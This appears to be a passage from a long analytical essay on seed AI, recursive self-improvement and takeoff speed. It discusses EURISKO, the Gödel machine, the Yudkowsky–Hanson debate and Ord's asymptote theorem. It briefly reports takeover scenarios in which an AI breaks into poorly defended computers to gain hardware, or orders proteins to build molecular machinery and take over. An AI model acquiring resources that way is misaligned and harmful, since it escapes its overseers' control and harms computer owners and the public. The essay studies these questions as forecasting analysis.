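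In mathematics, the program's new heuristics didn't lead to a continuing supply of better ones. About 500 hours of work on set theory and number theory produced a thousand candidate concepts, 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat regretted that none was a powerful heuristic specific to either field. He suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

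In 2002 Yudkowsky thought EURISKO's results might have been mildly exaggerated but were still unprecedented. He was surprised that so few later projects had reused its methods. By his standards, EURISKO falls somewhere between evolution and deliberate redesign. Its heuristics steered it towards promising changes, but it usually had to test a change to find out what the change did.

### The Gödel machine

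In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. LessWrong's entry on seed AI cites the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of a seed AI.

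The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including itself.

**The goal.** The designers supply a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to the machine's prospects. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment until the end of its life at time *T*:

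*u* = expected value of [*r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward the machine receives at step *t*. Any time it spends computing a proof reduces the time it has left to earn rewards.

The program contains a list of axioms, which are formal statements its proofs can use without proving them. Some specify how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory. Others give the initial software, the utility function, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The rest are standard rules of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself, since programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code.

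The proof searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each has a starting probability, usually higher for shorter programs. The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, a technique with probability *P* gets 2ⁱ × *P* steps of computing time, if that is at least one step. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. Every technique eventually runs, and no improbable one takes much of the computing time.

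**The rule for rewriting.** While it builds a proof, a technique can also propose a replacement program, called the switchprog. The machine runs it only after proving a statement of this form, for some specified time *t*₁:

*u*(switch at *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at *t*₁)

The machine then checks that *t*₁ has not already passed. If there is still time, it hands control to the switchprog, which can rewrite all the software.

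Suppose a machine earns one unit of reward for each task it completes, and each task takes 100 steps. A proposed rewrite of its code would cut this to 50 steps but take a million steps to install, and no other improvement is possible. With *R* steps of life remaining, the machine can earn *R*/100 if it keeps its current code and (*R* − 1,000,000)/50 if it switches, so switching is better whenever *R* is greater than two million. A machine that could prove this would switch early in its life and leave its code alone near the end.

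### An optimality theorem without a date

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", which seems to mean that it could not make a small improvement and miss a large one as a result. The proof is short. If the machine does not switch to a rewrite now, its proof searcher keeps running and may find a better one later. The value of not switching already includes that possibility, so a proof that switching is better also proves that the machine should not wait for another proposal.

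The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it is relative to the utility function and proof searcher that the designers chose. More importantly here, it applies only to rewrites that the machine proves worthwhile, and it does not guarantee that there will be any.

Some machines that must prove a rewrite useful before making it will never find such a proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore have to ignore an excellent rewrite forever because its axioms are too weak to establish the rewrite's value. Schmidhuber noted that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any rewrite useful. He considered this a minor worry because he thought people could do little with such improvements either.

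Even when a proof exists, the search may take any length of time. Schmidhuber showed that if some technique would find the proof in *f* steps, the searcher needs at most a fixed multiple of *f*, roughly 1/*P*, where *P* is the technique's probability. Computer scientists call this an optimal order of complexity, because the multiple does not grow as the problems get harder. But the multiple can be enormous, so a search that is optimal in this sense can still be impractical. Suppose that techniques are written with 16 possible instructions, all equally likely, so a technique *n* instructions long has probability 1/16ⁿ. Suppose also that the right technique needs a million steps and the computer performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. If the technique is five instructions long, the machine finds its proof within a few millionths of a second. If it is 50 instructions long, the search may take more than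 10⁴⁰ years.

The machine could in principle speed up its own proof searcher. Schmidhuber presents this as its main advantage over earlier designs, whose searchers were fixed. But the original, slow searcher has to find the first speed-up.

The first rewrite may be minor, changing only how the machine divides its time between solving problems and looking for proofs. Schmidhuber describes cases in which the best rewrite makes the machine stupider. For example, if it can get the maximum reward by repeating one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher to save time. A Gödel machine is therefore an exact design for self-rewriting, but the design doesn't imply that the machine will improve quickly or even become more intelligent.

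There is an irony in treating it as the formal version of seed AI. Yudkowsky wanted a mind that would understand its code and use whatever intelligence it had to redesign itself. The Gödel machine is extremely strict about which changes it accepts, but at first it finds them by working through possible proof techniques in a mechanical order. Its understanding of itself consists of what it can prove. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of 2025 with a similar name, replaces proofs with practical tests.)

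### A checklist

The texts on seed AI and these two precedents suggest four properties to look for in any system that someone describes as a seed AI:

- **Small:** it starts with abilities far below the human level and gets most of its later ability by improving itself. The word refers to ability, since even Yudkowsky's primitive mind might need a great deal of code.
- **Readable:** its abilities depend on code or other structures with distinct parts, and each part has a function that someone could identify.
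- **Self-understanding:** the system knows what its parts do well enough to predict how a change to one of them would affect the whole.
- **Self-editing:** the running system changes its own code, including the code that finds and makes improvements.

| | Seed AI as Yudkowsky planned it | EURISKO | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Yes, a complete but very weak mind | Yes, though its builder supplied much of its knowledge and many of its later improvements | It can be, since any starting problem solver is allowed |
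| **Readable** | Yes, through a special sense for code | Mostly, after Lenat divided its rules into short labelled pieces | Yes, because axioms describe the initial software and every hardware instruction |
| **Self-understanding** | Slight at first, and eventually a grasp of how the whole system produces intelligence | Weak, based mainly on records of what had worked | Whatever it can prove from its axioms |
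| **Self-editing** | Yes, at every level | Its rules could change, but edits to its control code failed and one part was off limits | Yes, all of its software, after a proof |

Each property is a matter of degree, and a system can have one without the others. Some computer viruses rewrite parts of their own code whenever they copy themselves, so that security software won't recognise them. They are small and self-editing, but they don't understand what their code is for, and the new versions are no better than the old. A code-analysis tool might be able to explain its own source code to a programmer but not change it.

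Whether a program is editing itself also depends on who makes the change and what is changed. If a program suggests a change to its own code and a person decides whether to install it, the person is still part of the loop, as Lenat was every morning. If a program writes code for a separate system, it is building a successor rather than editing itself, however good that system is.

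## Whether a program that rewrites itself must improve quickly

None of these four properties specifies a speed, so inferring a hard takeoff from the design requires a further argument. Yudkowsky made the best-known one in two December 2008 blog posts, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted. He concluded that a self-rewriting AI would improve either extremely fast or hardly at all.

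### How self-rewriting closes the loop

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone asks an AI to write a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming task, except that the AI already uses some such method for its own memories. If it finds a better one, it can install it in itself and start the next task with a better memory. Agriculture fed more inventors and science gave them better procedures, but people have never been able to redesign their own brains in this way.

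Yudkowsky divided history into two long periods in which whatever did the improving stayed much the same. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly increasing rate, while its own method hardly changed. Then people with roughly constant brains accumulated knowledge, which grew exponentially or a little faster. (In a postscript he admitted that he wasn't sure what it meant for knowledge, as opposed to the production of goods, to grow exponentially.) A self-rewriting AI would differ from both cases because its improvements would change the program making them.

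He illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total received rises in a straight line, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. With *m* as the yearly interest and *t* as the number of years, the total is

*y* = *m* · *t*

If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows faster the larger it gets. Writing d*y*/d*t* for its rate of growth, and now using *m* for the rate of interest,

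d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*

The solution is exponential growth, *y* = eᵐᵗ, for a holding that starts at 1. Over 50 years, a $100 bond at 10 percent a year earns $500 if the owner spends the interest and about $11,600 if the owner reinvests it.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving an equation like this. He used the two equations to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue. In an AI, better thinking algorithms would lead to better research methods, then to more knowledge, then to better programs, including new thinking algorithms. This feedback loop would magnify any tendency to speed up or slow down, so "it should either flatline or blow up". To advance at a moderate pace, the AI would need returns that diminished at exactly the right rate. He called this narrow possibility the soft-takeoff keyhole.

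Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that self-improvement would stall. An optimising compiler can process its own source code and produce a version of itself that runs, say, 50 percent faster, but it can do this only once. EURISKO improved some of its heuristics and then stalled. An infant AI would also stall without programmers to push it along. Yudkowsky later told Hanson that most self-improving AIs would not take off, and that one whose output stayed flat could remain stuck for a billion years. In his argument, then, self-rewriting makes a moderate pace of improvement unlikely but doesn't guarantee a fast one.

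### How narrow the keyhole is

His evidence for good returns came from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yet the human brain did not require a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's, and each new species of early human did not take ten times as long to evolve as the one before. He argued that if natural selection, which works without foresight, met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, an AI that understood its own design was unlikely to meet crippling ones.

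He acknowledged that blind search and intelligent design might follow different laws. There may also be a selection effect, since only a species whose ancestors' brains had improved this far could ask the question. The evidence also ends at the human level, where a takeoff begins.

The equations don't show that slow self-improvement requires an exact law of diminishing returns. In d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*, where *y* is the program's ability, every positive value of *m* produces exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69/*m*. If *m* is 0.02 a year, ability doubles about every 35 years. If *m* is 0.1 an hour, it doubles about every seven hours. In both cases, the program feeds its gains back into itself.

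When readers pressed him on why an AI would be unlikely to improve at a moderate speed, Yudkowsky compared the speeds that people find moderate to the temperatures they can live in. Most of the universe is far hotter or colder, so a place picked at random would almost certainly fall outside that temperature range. He thought an AI's speed of improvement would probably fall outside the moderate range for the same reason.

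How narrow that range seems depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale from one hour to thirty years, the part from one month upwards covers nearly half. If the scale is extended to a billion years, the part between one month and thirty years covers only about a fifth. The comparison also treats the AI's speed as if it were drawn at random, although people would build the AI, choose its hardware and decide how thoroughly to test it. Its pace would therefore probably depend on theirs for some time.

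*Hard Takeoff* itself describes a slow seed AI. The AI runs on a thousand processors and is still improving itself, but it calculates that the changes it already has in mind will alone take another fifty years. Yudkowsky counted this as flatlining for practical purposes. But if those changes eventually took the AI far beyond human ability, the result would be a soft takeoff.

This AI speeds up by getting more hardware, either by breaking into poorly defended computers on the internet or by renting them. Yudkowsky supposed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times as effective. That would cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would benefit from the extra machines. Self-rewriting then adds to the acceleration, but the first jump comes from computers the AI could have used without rewriting itself.

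### Returns on reinvested thought

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI can use some of its thinking to improve its own thinking, and the question is how much improvement it gets in return. Yudkowsky chose the word "microeconomics" because an AI, like a company, would look for the improvements that take the fewest resources and try to get around obstacles. It might write better algorithms, buy faster computers or steal time on other people's.

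Yudkowsky introduced the idea of a return by describing the first artificial nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. He added that he was not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in the pile could split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky then set out three possibilities for AI.

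Self-improvement would fizzle if the return on an effort *w* were only its natural logarithm. An effort of one million units would then yield about 13.8 units. If the AI added these to its original effort, the next yield would be larger by only about 0.00001 units, and further rounds would change almost nothing. In this scenario, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only a little more than one copy would, and it is cheaper to employ people.

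In the "combustion" scenario, returns might be slightly better than break-even, as they have been for the world economy. As AIs gradually took over more of the work, growth would speed up. Yudkowsky cited Hanson's prediction that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. He attributed this general view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

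Returns might be much better than break-even and arrive quickly. In this explosion scenario, the AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and uses each gain "without the need to build new chip factories first". By the time these easy improvements run out, it can design proteins, order them from laboratories (some of which deliver within 72 hours) and use them to build molecular machinery.

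The speed of the explosion therefore depends on an assumption about how soon the AI can reinvest each gain. In Fermi's pile, for example, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Yudkowsky noted that if the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

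At *k* = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in either pile, so the average round must have lasted about a tenth of a second in Fermi's pile and less than a ten-thousandth of a second in the other. The speeds differ by a factor of 1,200, although the return on each round is the same.

Yudkowsky had already made a similar distinction in November 2008, when Hanson listed factors that might help one competitor pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky proposed adding "recursivity", which he defined as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He thought it helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term. If recursivity is a speed, it can be low, as it would be for a program that rewrites itself once a year.

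### What the design does not supply

A self-rewriting program can go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks only if three further things are true. Each improvement must leave enough good improvements to find. Each round of rewriting must be short. And the program must depend very little on things it cannot speed up, such as new data, physical experiments or new hardware.

A program designed to rewrite itself can make changes, but the design doesn't ensure that good changes exist or that the program can find them. Similarly, Hanson wrote in Hanson and Yudkowsky that when tools help improve one another, the mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. He counted no more than three such episodes in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky thought that an AI improving its own thinking algorithms would be a different kind of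 case. That is possible, but showing it requires evidence about those algorithms.

The time for one pass also depends on how long the change takes to test. A program can replace a sorting routine and check the new one in a second. A change to how it plans long projects is harder to check, because a fair test may require completing one. The program could skip the test, but it might then introduce a fault into the part of itself that looks for faults.

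Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one. He called this a very rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". If he was right, a seed AI might improve a great deal without new hardware. He also suspected that people make poor use of the experimental data they already have, so a better thinker could learn more from the same results. The AI would then need fewer experiments, though some questions would still require new measurements.

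Hanson doubted that such an AI could then quickly build whatever it needed, or that a few mail-order proteins would be enough for it to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why not, since ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence. A week-old machine that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into a small manufacturing industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Ribosomes show that small factories are possible, but an AI might still have to try many designs that fail before it finds the right ones.

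### Architecture and content

Hanson also doubted that improving an AI's basic algorithms would add as much to its ability as Yudkowsky supposed. He thought that most ability comes from content, meaning the many particular facts, skills and methods a mind has acquired. A surgeon and an accountant have much the same kind of brain, and each became competent through years of learning. If an AI is similar, its central algorithms account for only a small part of its ability, and it has to acquire most of the rest piece by piece.

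Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, the project Lenat began after EURISKO, in which staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from his earlier programs that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and Hanson found this explanation persuasive.

Hanson also questioned whether a self-rewriting AI would be as new as Yudkowsky claimed. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he said that almost anything can be described either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar. Earlier new kinds of growth had also made further kinds possible, so the question was how closely those cases resembled an AI that changes its own architecture. He later added that if Yudkowsky's "recursion" just meant a growth equation with a higher power in it, it was an open question which AIs would grow that way.

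Yudkowsky answered that people overlook the algorithms in their own brains because introspection doesn't reveal them. Everyone they meet has nearly the same algorithms, so differences in knowledge seem to explain everything. They have to look at a chimpanzee to see what happens when the algorithms vary. In his view, programmers who typed facts into a system without the right algorithms got only "a tape recorder playing back human words". He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. He also argued that a comparison with earlier growth can't show that the new feedback loop makes no difference if the comparison is too general to include the loop.

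Yudkowsky was right that content is useless without algorithms that can learn from it and apply it. A chimpanzee can live in a library for years without learning to read. But content can still take a long time to acquire. A human baby already has human algorithms and still takes about twenty years to become a competent adult. An AI that rewrote itself to learn ten times as efficiently would still need content to learn from.

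If the content the AI lacked was already in books and databases, the AI might absorb that content at electronic speed. If it had to learn by treating patients or running a factory, better algorithms would save much less time. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest for skills that nobody has written down and weakest for subjects such as mathematics, where a program can generate its own problems and check the answers.

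### Limits on self-improving software

Yampolskiy's 2015 survey collected theoretical limits on what any self-improving program could do. Some are physical limits, since the speed of light, quantum effects and gravity restrict how much computation a given piece of matter can perform, whatever software it runs. Yudkowsky accepted that such limits exist but expected them to be very high compared with the human brain. If so, they would eventually stop a takeoff without making it slow.

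Another limit in the survey comes from a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney and concerns programs that receive no outside information. Suppose that such a program rewrites itself *n* times by a fixed procedure, with no random choices. Anyone with the original program and the number *n* could reproduce the latest version by running the same procedure *n* times. The shortest full description of the latest version therefore can't be much longer than the original program plus the digits of *n*:

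information in version *n* ≤ information in the original + log₂ *n* + a constant

A thousand rewrites add at most about 10 bits of information, and a million add about 20.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because information in this sense is not the same as ability. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play, but working it out would take an enormous amount of calculation. An isolated program could become much better at chess, at proofs and at writing efficient code, but it could not learn the street plan of a city it had no information about, however many times it rewrote itself. The result therefore gives a precise reason to think that a program with no outside information would improve very unevenly. It also supports Hanson's view that an AI must get much of its content from outside.

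A self-improving program would face some practical difficulties even with plenty of information. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists several, including how to measure a new version's intelligence, how to test it, and how a parent program relates to its child. Turchin also expects diminishing returns at every level where an AI might improve itself, from its hardware and learning to its code and goals. Yet he argues that small improvements at several levels, together with the power of learning, could produce a mild form of superintelligence even without recursion. These difficulties therefore don't rule out superhuman AI, but careful measurement and testing would take time in each round of self-improvement.

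### Ord's theorem

Yudkowsky's equations treat improvement as something that flows continuously, and so do many growth models of automated research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this simplification has large effects. Consider an AI whose ability *A* grows at a rate equal to its own square:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*²

If *A* starts at 1, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). Ability reaches 2 when *t* is 0.5, 10 when *t* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *t* is 0.999. It passes every finite level before *t* = 1, so the curve climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at that point. Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely able on a particular date. A model with an asymptote may still describe part of the rise well, but growth must follow a different pattern before the asymptote is reached.

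Real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the howl seems to rise smoothly, but it rises in steps because the sound has to cross the room each time. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second. Ignoring steps that short makes little difference, but in AI development a step may last months.

Let *A*(*n*) be the AI's ability after *n* passes round the loop, and let *f* give the size of the next gain, which depends on the ability so far:

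*A*(*n* + 1) = *A*(*n*) + *f*(*A*(*n*))

If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and ability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each pass takes a year, the AI reaches that last figure after five years, and its ability remains finite at every later date. The same is true of a function that rises faster than the square, although the numbers are larger.

To connect passes with dates, Ord defines the generation time *T*(*n*) as the time that pass *n* takes. The AI finishes pass *n* at time *T*(1) + *T*(2) + … + *T*(*n*). His theorem states that ability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

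*T*(1) + *T*(2) + *T*(3) + … has a finite total

*f*(*A*(0)) + *f*(*A*(1)) + *f*(*A*(2)) + … grows without bound

He calls the condition on gains the boundlessness condition and the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time.

If the generation times have no finite total, the AI completes only finitely many passes before any given date. Each pass adds a finite amount, so its ability on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite total, its ability stays below a fixed ceiling however many passes it completes. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, the AI completes infinitely many passes before a certain date, and its ability grows past every level by then.

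The total time can grow without limit even if each pass is shorter than the last. This happens, though very slowly, if the passes take 1 day, ½ day, ⅓ day, ¼ day and so on. If each pass takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's illustration with faster computers, the total is finite. The gains must also add up without limit, which is a much easier condition to meet, since adding 1 on every pass is enough. But if the first pass raises a program's ability by 100 percent, the next by 50 percent, the next by 25 percent and so on, its ability never reaches five times the starting level, even if each pass takes a millisecond.

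Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found a similar result in a model where each gain in ability takes effect after a fixed delay. Any such delay, however short, prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time. When returns are strong, growth is still faster than exponential, because the logarithm of ability grows by roughly the same factor during each delay. In a separate version, improvements arrive at random moments without a delay. Even an observer who knew every parameter of that version would remain just as uncertain about the time left, relative to its length, as the explosion approached. Li and colleagues do not offer their numbers as forecasts.

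### An asymptote is not a measure of speed

Ord's theorem is about whether growth becomes infinite by some date. A hard takeoff only has to cover a finite distance in a short time, so the theorem doesn't prove that hard takeoffs are nearly impossible. One of his pairs of examples shows the difference, if we assume that both loops start with an ability of 1 and take one day for the first pass.

Suppose a program rewrites itself in a loop where pass *n* takes 1/*n* days and multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. The total time grows without limit, so ability has no vertical asymptote. In a second loop, pass *n* takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ days, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to ability. Ability still grows without limit, but the total time is finite, so there is a vertical asymptote after about 101 days.

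Yet the loop without an asymptote is much faster at the start. Its ability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth pass, a little over two days in, it is a number with 620 digits. The other loop rises from 1 to only about 70 by day 50. An observer would call the first a hard takeoff and might not notice the second for weeks.

A program that rewrites itself faster each time can still improve slowly for decades. If the first pass takes twenty years and each later pass takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many passes fit into forty years, but only two are finished in the first thirty.

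Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily short. Some improvement loops take decades, such as designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving how a large network is trained takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the ordinary code around a trained network, may take seconds. But he expects the quickest loops to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

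Once generation times reach a floor, an AI that gains the same percentage in every pass grows exponentially, at a pace set by the floor. If the floor is two months, the pace is moderate on a human scale, without the precisely tuned diminishing returns that Yudkowsky's keyhole argument calls for. This requires the percentage to stay roughly constant, which Ord finds quite plausible but does not prove. If gains followed the square of ability instead, five passes of two months would multiply ability by more than three million in ten months.

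### Ten doublings

Suppose an AI doubles its ability in every pass, and ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, are enough to take it from human level to far beyond. The gains are the same in every row of this table, and only the time per pass differs.

| Time for each pass | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 60 days | 600 days | 1,200 days |
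| 60 days at first, then half as long each time | Just under 120 days | Just under 120 days |
| The same, but never below 10 days | 175 days | 275 days |

In the last row, the first three passes take 60, 30 and 15 days. Half of 15 would be 7.5, which is below the floor, so the remaining seven passes take 10 days each:

60 + 30 + 15 + (7 × 10) = 175 days

With the floor, the AI has completed four doublings by day 120 and is 16 times as able as at the start. Its ability would otherwise become infinite that day.

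If a hard takeoff is one that lasts hours to weeks, only the ten-hour takeoff is hard. The takeoffs of 175 and 600 days fall between hard and soft. The choice of ten doublings is arbitrary, and a different number would change all these durations.

A self-rewriting program could belong in any row. It might belong in the first if it can find, install and test a useful change to its code within an hour. If each new version has to pass a two-month trial, the program belongs in the second row, even though it writes all its own code. Failed attempts also add time. If a program needs 100 one-hour attempts to find each change that doubles its ability, ten doublings will take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

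In general, if the program needs *N* passes to get from human level to far beyond it, the takeoff lasts

*T*(1) + *T*(2) + … + *T*(*N*)

The number of passes needed depends on how much the program gains from each, and no number may be enough if the gains shrink too quickly. The time for each pass depends on how long the program takes to find a change, make it, test it and obtain whatever it needs from outside. Self-rewriting removes some of this time, because the program doesn't have to wait for a programmer to install each change or for engineers to build a separate successor. Removing those waits could shorten a takeoff from years to weeks if they took up most of each pass, but would barely shorten it if most of the time went on experiments.

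## Whether a very fast takeoff needs a program that rewrites itself

The same sum gives the length of a takeoff in which no program edits its own code. Such a takeoff could still last only days if each pass were very short, or if a single large step were enough. Writers have proposed at least four ways to get a fast takeoff without self-rewriting, which differ greatly in speed: a sudden increase in computers or copies, faster chips that speed up chip design, a much better learning algorithm, and automated researchers that build their successors.

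### More computers or more copies

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next one would cost little, because one machine can quickly transfer its memory to another. People can't do this, so each new surgeon has to go through medical school.

The number of human-level AIs could therefore rise as fast as their owners could find computers to run them. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that shortly after AI can do all the work of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs with the ability and speed of a person. None of these writers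 says how long the copying would take, but hours or days seems a fair guess if the chips were already installed and switched on.

It is less clear how far a crowd of copies would exceed human ability. Economists who model research usually assume that people working at the same time get in one another's way, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. If each doubling of the workforce multiplied its output by about 1.5, a million copies would achieve only about 3,200 times as much as one. Solomonoff, by contrast, thought that multiplying a single large machine's capacity by *n* would multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*. He reasoned that the parts of one machine could share everything, whereas two scientists communicate through speech, which is slow and leaves out most of what each knows. Neither assumption comes from measurements of AIs doing research.

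The increase also happens only once, because it stops when the available chips are full. After that, a million copies of a competent adult could finish years of work in a day, but they might be unable to follow an idea that no competent adult could follow. They would reach the finishing level if it were defined by output, but might not if it were defined by quality of thought. AI output can therefore jump within days by this route without any self-rewriting, but the jump may not amount to a full takeoff.

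### Faster chips for the designers of chips

Solomonoff also built one of the earliest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. In his model, artificial computer scientists make computers cheaper, which lets their owners run more artificial computer scientists. This is close to the argument about faster computers that Yudkowsky later used. Solomonoff wrote it as two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* · *x*

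d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *g* · *c*

Here *t* is time in years, and *c* is the size of the partly artificial community of computer scientists, which starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on new machines. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The constant *g* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes *x* double every four years if *c* stays at 1. Together, the equations give

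d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *g*(*c*² − 1)/2

Because the community's growth depends on the square of its size, *c* becomes infinite at a definite time. Solomonoff calculated that this would happen after 4.62 years if *R* is 1, after 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01. (Solving his equation again gives times about a tenth of a year shorter, which makes no difference here.)

He thought the middle case was realistic. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million, and a budget of $10 million a year would make *R* equal to 0.1. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and estimated instead that the community would be at least 100 times as large after 11 years.

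Eleven years is a soft takeoff, but the end of the curve is much steeper. In the same model, the community needs only about 38 days to grow from 100 times its original size to 1,000 times. But at that pace, a new chip would have to go from an idea to a working machine in days. Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means the equations are breaking down. His equations depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

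Even a less generous assumption about chips can give a finite total time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a version by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which computers don't have to double in speed with each generation. Suppose that the machines of generation *n* are *n*² times as fast as the original ones and that the first generation takes two years. All the generations together then take

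2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 3.3 years

If they are only *n* times as fast, the total has no limit. Ord adds that the chip industry has needed more and more workers and capital to keep improving, and that practical limits constrain how quickly it can produce a new generation.

No program edits its own code in either model; only the hardware improves. Solomonoff expected self-improving programs, and listed a machine that "could usefully work on the problem of self-improvement" among the milestones on the way to human-level AI. But his equations for what happens after human level don't include software self-improvement.

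### A learning algorithm that nobody has found yet

Byrnes describes a route to superintelligence that could take days. He expects large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, never to become superintelligent, however much their makers add to them. He thinks somebody will eventually discover a very different learning algorithm, similar to the one the human brain uses, and that progress will then be extremely fast.

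Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, unmodified, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be found, and that once a machine has this core, nobody will need a separate research project to teach it robotics or industrial design, because the machine can work them out for itself as people do.

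He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such an AI from scratch to human level, using less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest language models of 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten of the more powerful data-centre chips and to take a couple of weeks to train the AI from random weights to adult human ability. He says these numbers rest on his opinions about what the brain computes.

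Byrnes expects superintelligence to require between 0 and 30 person-years of research after the new kind of AI first does anything impressive. He compares this with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that puts the same gap at millions of person-years. In calendar time, he allows between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run might take the AI from obscurity to superintelligence within about a week.

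He starts counting before the AI reaches human level, when the new algorithm still looks irrelevant, so the takeoff itself would be shorter than his totals. Two years of development might include a takeoff of a few weeks.

Byrnes is explicit that this needs no recursive self-improvement. He uses a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think recalcitrance will be high but automated researchers will supply enough effort to outweigh it. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low, so an ordinary amount of human effort will be enough. AI might still help improve itself near the end, but this would only shorten a period that was already short. He disagrees with Yudkowsky here, arguing that by the time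 an AI is brilliant at AI research, it will be brilliant at nearly everything else too, and the controversial part of the takeoff will be over.

**How quickly training can cross the human range**

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, is a small, real example of fast improvement. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of it rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. An ordinary training program adjusted AlphaGo Zero's weights throughout those 25 hours, and AlphaGo Zero never edited its own source code.

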